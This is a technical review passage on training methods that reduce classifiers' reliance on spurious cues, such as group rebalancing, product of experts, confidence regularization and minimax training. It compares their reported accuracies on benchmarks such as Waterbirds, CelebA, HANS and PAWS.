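The broadest comparison comes from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which a model has to identify toxic online comments and the cue is any mention of an identity such as a gender or religion. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings with five runs each and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. (The paper calls repeating "reweighting".)

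| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI (negation) | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal labels, discarding | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Equal labels, repeating | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Equal groups, discarding | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Equal groups, repeating | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

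On every dataset, balancing the groups worked better than balancing only the labels. Discarding examples and repeating examples gave similar results once the groups were equal in size, with differences no larger than the variation between runs. Group DRO was clearly better only on MNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that its flexible weights suit a cue that matters for only a small part of the data.

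Discarding was much less sensitive to how long training lasted. Without early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, average worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 12 points for repeating groups and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for discarding. Discarding was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 33. Idrissi and colleagues therefore recommend trying it first. But they didn't report average accuracies, so their results can't show which method loses least on easy cases.

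Repeating with early stopping is more like discarding than it looks. With the invented dataset, one training pass of 2,000 draws takes 500 from each cell, so the model sees each rare pair about five times but sees only about 43% of the common pairs.

Ordinary training also did surprisingly well. Idrissi and colleagues got worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 47.8% and 63.7% in the 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. A wider search for good settings probably explains much of the difference. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer should therefore label the groups in the validation set and retune the existing training before changing the training data. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of better tuning for the effect of rebalancing.

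### When the developer knows only the labels

When nobody has recorded which examples show the cue, the developer can balance only the labels. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that each way of balancing them can fail.

On CelebA and CivilComments, when labels were balanced by repeating or upweighting examples, worst-group accuracy collapsed over a long training run to no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting the rare group within the smaller label, such as blond men, because the model sees those examples so often. Stopping early seemed to prevent it.

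Discarding avoided that problem but did badly on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to one, so discarding landbirds at random until the classes are equal cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. In CelebA, blond is the smaller label, so discarding keeps all the blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. Whether discarding helps therefore depends on whether the rare examples have the larger or the smaller label, which this developer doesn't know.

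As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues suggest discarding some examples of the larger label, then repeating examples of the smaller one to make up the difference. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%, after discarding down to a ratio of 2 to 1) and CivilComments (77.6%, at 3 to 1). Discarding alone was best on CelebA, with 74.1%. On all three datasets, a developer could have found the best method without knowing the cue, by choosing the one with the highest accuracy on the label it classified less accurately.

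Groups that don't match the cue can also make group DRO useless. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, give an example with two equal groups and two labels, A and B:

| Share of inputs with label B | Cue absent | Cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Group 2 | 0% | 50% |

If the cue is equally common in both groups, reweighting the groups cannot remove the link between the cue and the label. In each group, label B is 50 percentage points more common with the cue than without it, so the same is true of any mixture of the two. The developer has to reweight examples within the groups instead.

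### Rebalancing only the last layer

Last-layer retraining lets a developer discard most of the data without having to train the whole network on what is left. The developer first trains the network normally on all the data, then resets its final layer and retrains only that layer on a smaller held-out set. This can work if the network has learned to detect the core evidence but its final layer relies too much on the cue.

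Earlier researchers had found that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out set was unbalanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their experiments didn't support their first hypothesis, that retraining helped because the held-out images were new to the network. Retraining produced large gains only when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set. When the balance was the same, it was no better than ordinary training. Two methods that seemed to work without balanced groups turned out to be balancing them indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the original model got wrong.

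Recent results suggest that retraining the last layer on balanced data works about as well as group DRO. *SAGE* (2026) lists these accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced last layer | 93.3 | 92.9 | 91.3 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO | 92.0 | 89.9 | 93.9 | 88.9 |

Balanced last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the held-out set, which makes it much cheaper to prepare than group DRO.

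Other recent methods guess the groups and then rebalance them. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) does this and also changes the network's internal features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1%, while average accuracy fell by 1.7 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 84.3%, but average accuracy fell by 6.9 points.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports that rebalancing with guessed groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% and lowered accuracy on each common group by one to two points. The method labeled about twice as many images rare as really were, so a rough guess may be good enough. This result comes from a single training run, but the gain is large compared with the variation that Idrissi and colleagues found between runs on Waterbirds.

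### The rare examples that are already there

All these methods rely on counterexamples already in the data. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested how much those examples matter by removing them. They counted 727 pairs in MNLI with full word overlap and a label other than entailment. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably with a stricter definition of overlap.)

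Tu and colleagues sorted the non-implied pairs by overlap and removed progressively more of them, starting with the highest. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply, while removing the same number of random pairs left it unchanged. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pre-trained models were close to chance. That is about 25,000 pairs, so removing pairs with partial overlap must also have contributed to the fall.

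Removing less data on the duplicate-question task gives a clearer result. Tu and colleagues trained BERT on the Quora questions and several related datasets, then tested it on the high-overlap question pairs in PAWS.

| Removed from the Quora training data | Quora accuracy (%) | PAWS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 45.9 |
| 228 random pairs | 91.3 | 44.3 |
| 228 non-duplicates with the same words | 91.3 | 38.2 |

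Those 228 pairs are about 0.06% of the training data, and an ordinary test score does not show that they matter. Someone who cleans a dataset by deleting unusual examples could make a model rely more on a shortcut without noticing.

*Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) seems to contradict this. Rajaee and colleagues studied a method from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) that trains BERT normally on MNLI, then continues training on the examples that a much simpler model never learned, or learned and then forgot. They removed the overlap counterexamples from this second set, which had about 66,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

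| BERT training | MNLI | HANS easy | HANS hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 |
| With second stage | 82.7 | 91.8 | 55.9 |
| Second stage without 782 full-overlap counterexamples | 82.8 | 93.2 | 50.3 |
| Second stage without 6,350 counterexamples with at least 80% overlap | 83.2 | 93.5 | 51.1 |

About four fifths of the gain on hard cases remained after both removals. Rajaee and colleagues concluded that the removed examples aren't the main reason the method works. The results were more mixed for RoBERTa, which kept 83% of its gain after the smaller removal but only 59% after the larger one.

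The two findings are compatible, because Rajaee and colleagues removed the counterexamples only from the second stage. The model had already trained on them in the first stage, and the second may have led it to use something it had learned from them. Removing the counterexamples from both stages would test this. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that the model needs some counterexamples, but not necessarily in every stage.

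Rajaee and colleagues also found that the lower row of the invented table matters in practice. Among pairs with little word overlap (under 20%), BERT correctly classified 96.7% of those in which the first sentence did not imply the second, but only 55.5% of those in which it did. Three debiasing methods designed for the usual overlap problem barely reduced this opposite one. A developer who balances only the pairs with full overlap should therefore also check those with little overlap.

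#### How long to train

Rare examples take longer to learn. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. But Rajaee and colleagues found much smaller gains from extra training. Going from 3 to 20 passes raised BERT's accuracy on hard HANS cases from 29.3% to 32.6%, and RoBERTa's stayed at 48.2%.

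This advice applies to data that the developer hasn't rebalanced. Long training on repeated examples caused the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues observed, probably because the model memorises rare examples sooner when it sees them so often. In both cases, the developer should decide when to stop training by checking accuracy on the rare groups.

### Small datasets

Models trained on small datasets tend to rely on the shortcut. Rajaee and colleagues first tested BERT on HANS by prompting it, without training it on the task, and found little bias. They then trained it on small samples of MNLI and on samples balanced by degree of word overlap. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

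| Examples per label | Sampling | MNLI | HANS easy | HANS hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 42.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| 32 | Random | 46.9 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| 32 | Balanced | 45.7 | 82.2 | 21.5 |
| 512 | Random | 61.4 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 512 | Balanced | 53.2 | 86.8 | 15.8 |

After training on 32 random examples per label, the model already answered "implied" almost every time on HANS. Adding hundreds more examples didn't help, although BERT reached 29.3% on the hard cases after training on all of MNLI. A small random sample contains very few counterexamples, and the overlap rule is easier to learn from it than grammar is.

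Balancing helped only partly, and at 512 examples per label it lowered MNLI accuracy by 8 points. HANS scores after balancing also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to about 22 points on hard cases.

Discarding examples removes the link between cue and label but also shrinks the dataset, which makes the core evidence harder to learn. Discarding down to 224 images worked on Waterbirds because the network had already learned useful visual features from a much larger collection. BERT did not learn enough grammar from a few hundred balanced sentence pairs to do well on HANS. If equal groups would leave only a few hundred examples, a developer should compare discarding with partial discarding and with retraining only the last layer, and consider collecting more of the rare examples.

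## Changing the training objective

Rebalancing requires separating examples that show the cue from examples that don't, but many cues, such as word overlap, vary by degree. A developer can instead keep all the data and change the loss so that each example's influence depends on how well a bias-only model already predicts its label. After training, the main model runs without the bias-only model.

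### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, proposed the best-known method at about the same time. It has four steps:

1. Train a bias-only model on the surface cue and freeze it. Call its probabilities for the possible answers b.
2. For each training example, multiply the main model's probability for each answer, p, by the bias-only model's, and rescale the results to add up to 1. As a formula, the combined prediction is softmax(log p + log b).
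3. Compute the usual loss on the combined prediction, but update only the main model.
4. In use, drop the bias-only model and answer from p.

Suppose the possible answers are "implied" and "not implied", and the bias-only model gives "implied" a probability of 0.95 because the words overlap. Before training, the main model gives each answer 0.5. Each example pushes up the main model's score for the right answer, and the size of that push (the gradient on the score) is 1 minus the probability of the right answer used in the loss. If the right answer is "implied", the push is 0.5 in ordinary training. In product of experts, the combined probability is already 0.95, so the push is 0.05, a tenth as much. Once the main model gives the right answer 0.8, the combined probability is 0.987 and the push is 0.013, compared with 0.2 in ordinary training.

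For a counterexample with the same overlap, the combined probability of the correct answer, "not implied", is 0.05, so the push towards it is 0.95, nineteen times that of the easy example. If the cue is right for 95 of every 100 such pairs, the easy pairs push towards "implied" with a total strength of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, and the hard pairs push away from it with a total strength of 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. The two cancel, so overlap alone does not push the main model towards either answer.

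Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that the cue and the core evidence are independent once the answer is known, so the odds from the two sources multiply. In the earlier example, the cue was right 90% of the time and the core evidence 80%, which gives odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. When both point to the same answer, the combined odds are 36 to 1. The bias-only model provides the 9 to 1 odds and the main model provides the remaining 4 to 1. The main model therefore gives its answer a probability of 80%, like the model that ignored the cue in that example. This means the 20-point loss on easy cases occurs even when the method works as intended.

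#### When the bias-only model is overconfident

The pushes cancel only if the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose it gives "implied" a probability of 0.99 when the cue is right 95% of the time, and consider an input whose core evidence favours "implied" by 2 to 1. The true odds are 19 × 2 = 38 to 1. The bias-only model has already supplied 99 to 1, so the main model has to supply odds of 38 to 99, which is a probability of 28%. The main model therefore overcorrects and answers "not implied", although the cue and the core evidence both favour "implied".

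Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, proved a general version of this for two equally common answers. The ideal debiased model gives a different answer from the best in-distribution one exactly when the bias-only model assigns that in-distribution answer a higher probability than the full input justifies. They then adjusted the bias-only model's probabilities to match how often it was right, and used the adjusted probabilities to train BERT. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the word-overlap cue, averaged over five runs.

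| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 68.1 |
| Product of experts, adjusted bias-only model | 84.1 | 70.7 |

The adjustment recovered nearly all of the loss on MNLI. The extra gain on HANS is less certain, because the standard deviations there were 1.5 to 3.4 points.

The result was different for a bias-only model that read only the hypothesis. That model was underconfident, so raising its confidence made the debiasing stronger. MNLI accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.7%, while accuracy on a set of hard examples stayed at 79.4%. Still, the check takes little compute because it involves only this small model.

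### Reweighting by the bias-only model

A simpler method multiplies each example's loss by 1 minus the bias-only model's probability for the true label. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, added an exponent, γ, that controls the strength:

loss = (1 − b)^γ × ordinary loss

Debiased focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the probability the bias-only model gives the correct label. An easy example with b = 0.95 keeps 0.05 of its normal weight when γ is 1 and 0.0025 when γ is 2, the default. A counterexample with b = 0.05 counts 19 times as much as that easy example when γ is 1 and 361 times as much when γ is 2. At γ = 2, the counterexamples can therefore outweigh the easy examples in total even when the bias-only model is accurate.

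The loss on easy cases depends heavily on the main model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT and InferSent, an older model without BERT's pre-training. They used SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI but with premises taken from image captions. The hard set contains pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

| Model | Training | SNLI test (%) | SNLI hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | Ordinary | 84.2 | 68.9 |
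| | Product of experts | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| | Debiased focal loss | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| BERT | Ordinary | 90.5 | 80.5 |
| | Product of experts | 90.1 | 82.2 |
| | Debiased focal loss | 89.6 | 83.0 |

With the focal loss, InferSent lost 10.7 points on the ordinary test and gained 4.1 on the hard set, while BERT lost 1.0 and gained 2.5. He He and colleagues also found that weaker models lost more accuracy on MNLI when they applied product of experts with a bias-only model built from overlap and negation features. BERT's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%, ESIM's from 78.1% to 68.9%, and that of the Decomposable Attention model, which ignores word order, from 72.2% to 58.8%. Losing the information in the cue would explain this, because a weaker model is less able to use the core evidence without it.

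They also tried deleting every example that the bias-only model got right, about two thirds of MNLI. BERT's accuracy fell to 51.7%. The smaller dataset can't be the main reason, since BERT learns MNLI well from far fewer examples than the remaining third. In the remaining examples, the bias-only model's top prediction is always wrong, so the main model can learn to avoid it. The Decomposable Attention model's accuracy was only 26.8%, worse than random guessing, when they deleted the examples that a model without word order could solve.

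#### More than one cue

Removing one shortcut doesn't remove others. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against clues in the hypothesis, its HANS score fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. Product of experts can handle two cues at once by multiplying in a second bias-only model. With both cues handled, BERT scored 68.0% on HANS and gained 1.1 points on the hard MNLI pairs, less than the 1.7 it gained when trained against the hypothesis clues alone.

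### Learned-mixin

Product of experts trusts the bias-only model equally on every input. Learned-mixin, also from Clark and colleagues, lets the main model set the amount of trust, g, for each input:

combined prediction = softmax(log p + g × log b)

The main model computes g from its own representation of the input. A formula keeps g above zero so that the model can't reverse the cue. Training would be ordinary at g = 0, and it is product of experts at g = 1. In the example with b = 0.95 and an untrained main model, the push from an easy pair is 0.5 at g = 0, 0.05 at g = 1 and 0.003 at g = 2.

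This helps when the cue is reliable on some inputs and not on others. Clark and colleagues tested such a case by adding symbols to MNLI. In 80% of the pairs, a symbol before the hypothesis gave the right label 90% of the time. In the other 20% of pairs, the symbol was random. A marker at the end of the hypothesis showed which kind of pair it was. The bias-only model saw only the first symbol, so it was just as confident when the symbol was random as when it was informative.

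| Training | Symbols as in training (%) | Random symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.9 | 63.2 |
| Product of experts | 85.0 | 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary, on data with random symbols | 78.9 | 78.9 |

On pairs where the marker showed that the symbol was random, the product-of-experts model gave the symbol's answer an average probability of only 22.5%. Ignoring the symbol would have given about 33%. The main model had learned to cancel the bias-only model's misplaced confidence, and it kept doing so after the bias-only model was removed. Learned-mixin avoided this by setting g to almost exactly 0 on those pairs and to about 1.9 on the others. Its average probability for the symbol's answer on the random pairs was 34.5%.

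Learned-mixin also worked well on questions about images, where the most common answer to each type of question differed between training and test data. For example, the most common answer to "What sport..." questions was "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data. Learned-mixin raised accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%, compared with 39.9% for product of experts.

The weakness is that the model can set g near zero everywhere and go back to learning the shortcut. This happened on SQuAD passages with an added sentence that resembled the question. The average g was 0.13, and the score stayed at about 42. Clark and colleagues then added a penalty that encourages a larger g. The average g rose to 5.2 and the score on these passages rose to 51.8, but the score on ordinary SQuAD passages fell from 80.6 to 75.9. They chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, so a developer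 without such data should expect a smaller gain.

### Confidence regularization

Utama and colleagues designed confidence regularization, in *Mind the Trade-off*, to avoid the loss on easy cases. Instead of reducing an easy example's influence, it lowers the confidence that the model should reach on that example:

1. Train a copy of the main model in the ordinary way. This copy is the teacher.
2. Train a bias-only model. For each training example, let β be the probability it gives to the true label.
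3. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescale them to add up to 1.
4. Train the main model to reproduce these scaled probabilities.

Suppose the teacher gives an easy pair 96% for entailment, 3% for neutral and 1% for contradiction. The main model's targets depend on β as follows:

| β | Entailment (%) | Neutral (%) | Contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 3 | 1 |
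| 0.5 | 78 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 32 | 30 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

At β = 0.95, entailment is still the most likely answer, but only by a small margin. The model can keep getting the pair right without becoming confident whenever it sees the cue. The scaling has no strength setting to tune, which helps because developers often lack validation data with hard cases.

The true label affects the main model only through the teacher and β, which may be a weakness. If the teacher confidently gets a counterexample wrong, β is low, so scaling barely changes the wrong answer and the main model learns it.

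#### Results on three tasks

Utama and colleagues compared the methods on BERT with five seeds each. On HANS, confidence regularization raised average accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1%, while accuracy on MNLI's development set stayed at 84.3%. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. That loss comes from a single run because test submissions were limited. Learned-mixin roughly maintained MNLI accuracy but reached only 64.9% on HANS.

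Confidence regularization raised accuracy on HANS from 52.7% to 66.5% on the subsequence cases and from 57.9% to 67.2% on the constituent cases, but by less than a point on the overlap cases. Some of the gain was unrelated to the cue, since training on the teacher's unscaled probabilities alone raised the HANS average to 64.4%.

The second task was fact-checking with FEVER. The out-of-distribution test balances the claims so that their wording gives no clue to the answer.

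| Training | FEVER (%) | Balanced claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8 | 57.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1 | 60.4 |
| Product of experts | 83.3 | 61.7 |
| Confidence regularization | 86.4 | 60.5 |

Confidence regularization had the best in-distribution score, but Xiong and colleagues point out that FEVER's development set has a different mix of labels from its training set. A method that changes how often the model predicts each label can therefore gain or lose accuracy on the development set for reasons unrelated to the cue.

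The third task was to detect duplicate questions, with Quora pairs for training and PAWS as the out-of-distribution test. Every method lost accuracy on duplicates:

| Training | Quora: duplicates | Quora: non-duplicates | PAWS: duplicates (easy) | PAWS: non-duplicates (hard) | Break-even share on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 | |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 | 61% |
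| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 | 61% |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 | 63% |

On PAWS, confidence regularization lost 6 points on easy cases and gained 10 on hard ones, while the other methods lost 26 or 27 and gained 40 or more. The break-even shares are almost the same, so on this task the methods differ mainly in how much they change BERT's results, and hardly at all in how many points they lose on easy cases for each point gained on hard ones.

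Utama and colleagues attribute the weak result to the large share of Quora examples that can be solved by word overlap alone. The bias-only model assigns the true label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of Quora examples, compared with 12% on MNLI. With two possible labels, a teacher confidence of 98% and a β of 0.9 produce a target of only 60%. When half of the targets are this weak, the model has little to learn from. The method did better once the training data included counterexamples from PAWS.

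#### Where the lost accuracy went

Utama and colleagues also found that most of product of experts' drop in MNLI accuracy came from the examples that the method had down-weighted. When they added the bias-only model back to the trained main model, MNLI accuracy returned to its original level, but performance on HANS fell back to its original poor level.

They conclude that the model gets too little incentive to learn from the easy examples, which in effect shrinks the training set. But the experiment is equally consistent with the model having lost the information in the cue. The bias-only model uses only the cue, so if adding that model restores the accuracy, the cue may be all that was missing. Ordinary training on a smaller dataset would help distinguish the two explanations.

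### HANS results by label

Average HANS scores don't show most of the trade-off. Min and colleagues compiled results by label for several methods, but two rows are misleading. The row for learned-mixin with a penalty contains the figures for Clark and colleagues' reweighting baseline, and the row for He and colleagues' method gives F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error, instead of accuracies. The table below therefore uses the original figures from Clark and colleagues (eight runs) and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues (four runs). All are BERT accuracies in per cent. The break-even share compares each method's average accuracies on easy and hard cases with those from the same group's ordinary training.

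| Group and training | MNLI | Easy: overlap | Easy: subsequence | Easy: constituent | Hard: overlap | Hard: subsequence | Hard: constituent | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clark:** ordinary | 84.2 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 49 | 8 | 22 | |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 55 | 8 | 26 | 92% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 84.0 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 65 | 13 | 30 | 81% |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 68 | 84 | 81 | 77 | 45 | 60 | 62% |
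| Product of experts | 83.0 | 54 | 69 | 71 | 81 | 63 | 69 | 57% |
| **Karimi Mahabadi:** ordinary | 84.5 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 49 | 7 | 20 | |
| Product of experts | 84.2 | 92 | 99 | 97 | 59 | 15 | 36 | 83% |
| Debiased focal loss | 84.0 | 85 | 94 | 91 | 71 | 24 | 50 | 73% |

The methods that gain the most on hard cases also have the lowest break-even shares. Learned-mixin gained 3.5 points on hard cases and lost almost nothing on easy ones. Clark and colleagues' version of product of experts gained 45 points on hard cases but lost 34 on easy ones, so it improves overall accuracy on inputs with the cue only if less than 57% of them are easy. In MNLI, 89% of the overlap pairs are easy. Ordinary test scores barely reflect this loss, since the same training lowered MNLI accuracy by only 1.3 points.

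The two versions of product of experts use the same formula and have similar overall HANS scores, 67.9% and 66.3%, yet one model gets 65% of the easy cases right and the other 96%. The difference must come from the bias-only models or from how the groups trained them. Part of the cause may be that Clark and colleagues gave entailment and non-entailment equal total weight when training their bias-only model, although only a third of MNLI is entailment. That would double the odds the bias-only model gives to entailment, and the main model would learn to halve them. Another difference is that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained their main and bias-only models together instead of one after the other.

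One method in Min and colleagues' comparison, the second stage of training on "forgettable" examples described earlier, did better than this pattern would suggest. It scored 77%, 91% and 93% on the three easy parts and 82%, 41% and 61% on the hard ones. Compared with Clark and colleagues' ordinary BERT, it gained about as much on hard cases as reweighting did and lost a little over half as much on easy ones. This comparison is rough because the two groups' ordinary models may have differed.

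None of these figures settles whether a model has become better at inference or merely answers "entailment" less often.

### When the developer can't name the shortcut

All the methods so far need a bias-only model, and building one usually requires knowing the cue. Two later methods are designed to find the easy examples automatically.

#### A shallow first model

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) relied on models' tendency to pick up surface cues early in training. To check this, they marked 30% of MNLI's training pairs with a symbol that usually gave away the label. After three passes through 2,000 examples, BERT got 98% of test pairs right when the symbol indicated the correct label and 8% when it indicated a wrong one.

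Self-debiasing trains a copy of the main model on a small random sample and uses it as the bias-only model for the rest of the data. The developer can then apply any of the methods above. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Ordinary BERT scored 84.5% on MNLI and 61.5% on HANS.

| Method | Overlap cue named: MNLI | Overlap cue named: HANS | Shallow model: MNLI | Shallow model: HANS | With annealing: MNLI | With annealing: HANS |
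|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 82.3 | 69.7 |
| Product of experts | 82.9 | 67.9 | 80.7 | 68.5 | 81.9 | 66.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.5 | 69.1 | 83.9 | 67.7 | 84.3 | 67.1 |

The shallow model worked about as well on HANS as a bias-only model built for word overlap, but it lowered MNLI scores by another 0.6 to 2.2 points. A likely reason is that it had learned some of the real task. In nine of ten training runs, it got 56–59% of the hard overlap examples in MNLI right, compared with 33% for guessing. In the tenth, it failed to learn anything. The main model would therefore have learned less from some examples that the shallow model had solved properly.

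Annealing reduces the extra loss by weakening the bias-only model as training goes on. It raises that model's probabilities to a power that falls gradually from 1 to 0.8, then rescales them. With two answers, a probability of 0.95 ends up at 0.91, so an easy example's push on an untrained model rises from 0.05 to 0.09. Annealing recovered about half of the extra MNLI loss for reweighting and product of experts. Letting the power fall to 0 brought the shortcut back on the duplicate-question task, even though most of the training had discouraged it.

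Utama and colleagues chose very confident shallow models to separate the easy examples more clearly. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that this was a mistake for product of experts. When they made a shallow model's probabilities more accurate, MNLI accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.3% and HANS accuracy from 69.0% to 70.7%.

Training without naming the cue may reduce several shortcuts at once. On four other inference datasets, confidence regularization with a shallow model improved accuracy by 0.4 to 3.0 points. With a bias-only model for word overlap, it improved accuracy on two of them and lowered it by about half a point on the other two. These differences are small, but they show that correcting for one cue can slightly lower accuracy on other datasets.

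#### Minimax training

Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, replaced the fixed bias-only model with a small network that sets the weight of each example and changes throughout training. The two networks have opposite goals:

minimise over the main model, maximise over the weighting network: sum of (weight × loss)

BERT was first trained normally for three passes over the data so that it would pick up the shortcuts. Training then alternated between updating BERT to reduce the weighted loss and updating the weighting network to increase it. The weighting network increases the loss by giving more weight to examples that BERT still gets wrong, many of which are counterexamples to the shortcuts. Every weight includes a fixed minimum, so no example drops out completely. The table shows the results with and without that minimum, in per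 cent.

| Test data | Ordinary | Minimax | Minimax, no minimum weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.6 | 80.1 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| FEVER | 85.7 | 85.4 | 81.7 |
| Balanced claims | 55.1 | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Quora | 90.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| PAWS | 36.0 | 53.7 | 51.3 |

Removing the minimum lowered in-distribution scores by another 3.5 to 4.1 points and also lowered all three out-of-distribution scores. This is the clearest evidence here of lost training signal. If the extra in-distribution drop had come from giving up the cue, the out-of-distribution scores should have risen. BERT must therefore have been learning something from the easy examples that was useful on both kinds of data.

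An example can also have a high loss because its label is wrong. Korakakis and Vlachos list a heavily weighted example with the premise "Some people do I know" and the hypothesis "I do know some people", which is labelled neutral, though many readers would call it entailment. They acknowledge that noisy labels can distort the weights the network assigns, so a developer should inspect the examples with the highest weights before trusting the result.

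They also applied minimax training to larger models. On HANS, the gain shrank as the ordinary model got better:

| Model | HANS: ordinary (%) | HANS: minimax (%) | PAWS: ordinary (%) | PAWS: minimax (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.6 | 72.8 | 36.0 | 53.7 |
| BERT-large | 71.6 | 77.3 | 38.6 | 57.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9 | 79.1 | 38.8 | 56.6 |
| XLNet-large | 76.1 | 78.6 | 44.7 | 62.9 |

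On PAWS, the gain stayed at about 18 points, perhaps because word overlap solves so many of the Quora examples that models still rely on it even with better pre-training. Korakakis and Vlachos don't report in-distribution accuracy for the three larger models, so it's unclear from their results whether the loss in accuracy shrinks with model size. XLNet-large, the biggest model in any of these experiments, has 355 million parameters, far fewer than current large language models, so the gains and losses on those models could be quite different.

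## Telling better judgement from a shifted threshold

A model can do better on hard cases without getting better at the task. If it answers "yes" less often when two texts share many words, it gets more hard cases right, where the correct answer is "no", and more easy cases wrong, where the correct answer is "yes". Most debiasing results show this combination of gains and losses. A developer needs to know whether training improved the model's judgement or only moved its threshold, because moving a threshold takes some labelled examples and no retraining.

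### Two numbers from two accuracies

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, separates better judgement from a shifted threshold. It assumes that the model gives each input a score and answers "yes" when the score is above a threshold. The content term measures how far apart the scores of easy and hard cases are. All of these inputs show the cue, so the cue alone can't separate them. The heuristic term measures how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on both kinds of case.

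Both terms come from the two accuracies:

content term = (z(easy) + z(hard)) / 2

heuristic term = (z(easy) − z(hard)) / 2

The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 98% becomes 2 and 16% becomes −1. A model that scores 84% on both easy and hard cases has a content term of 1 and a heuristic term of 0. A model that scores 98% on easy cases and 50% on hard ones has the same content term but a heuristic term of 1. If it instead scores 50% on easy cases and 98% on hard ones, the heuristic term is −1, which is a sign of overcorrection.

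The content and heuristic terms are another form of the standard measures that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) gives. Sensitivity (d′) is twice the content term, and the criterion (c) is the heuristic term with its sign reversed.

### PAWS: a moved threshold explains the gains

Utama and colleagues published only accuracies for their duplicate-question models, but those are enough to calculate both terms. The last column shows the accuracy ordinary BERT would reach on hard cases if only its threshold changed, by enough to match the debiased model's accuracy on easy cases.

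| Training | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Content term | Heuristic term | Hard accuracy from moving BERT's threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
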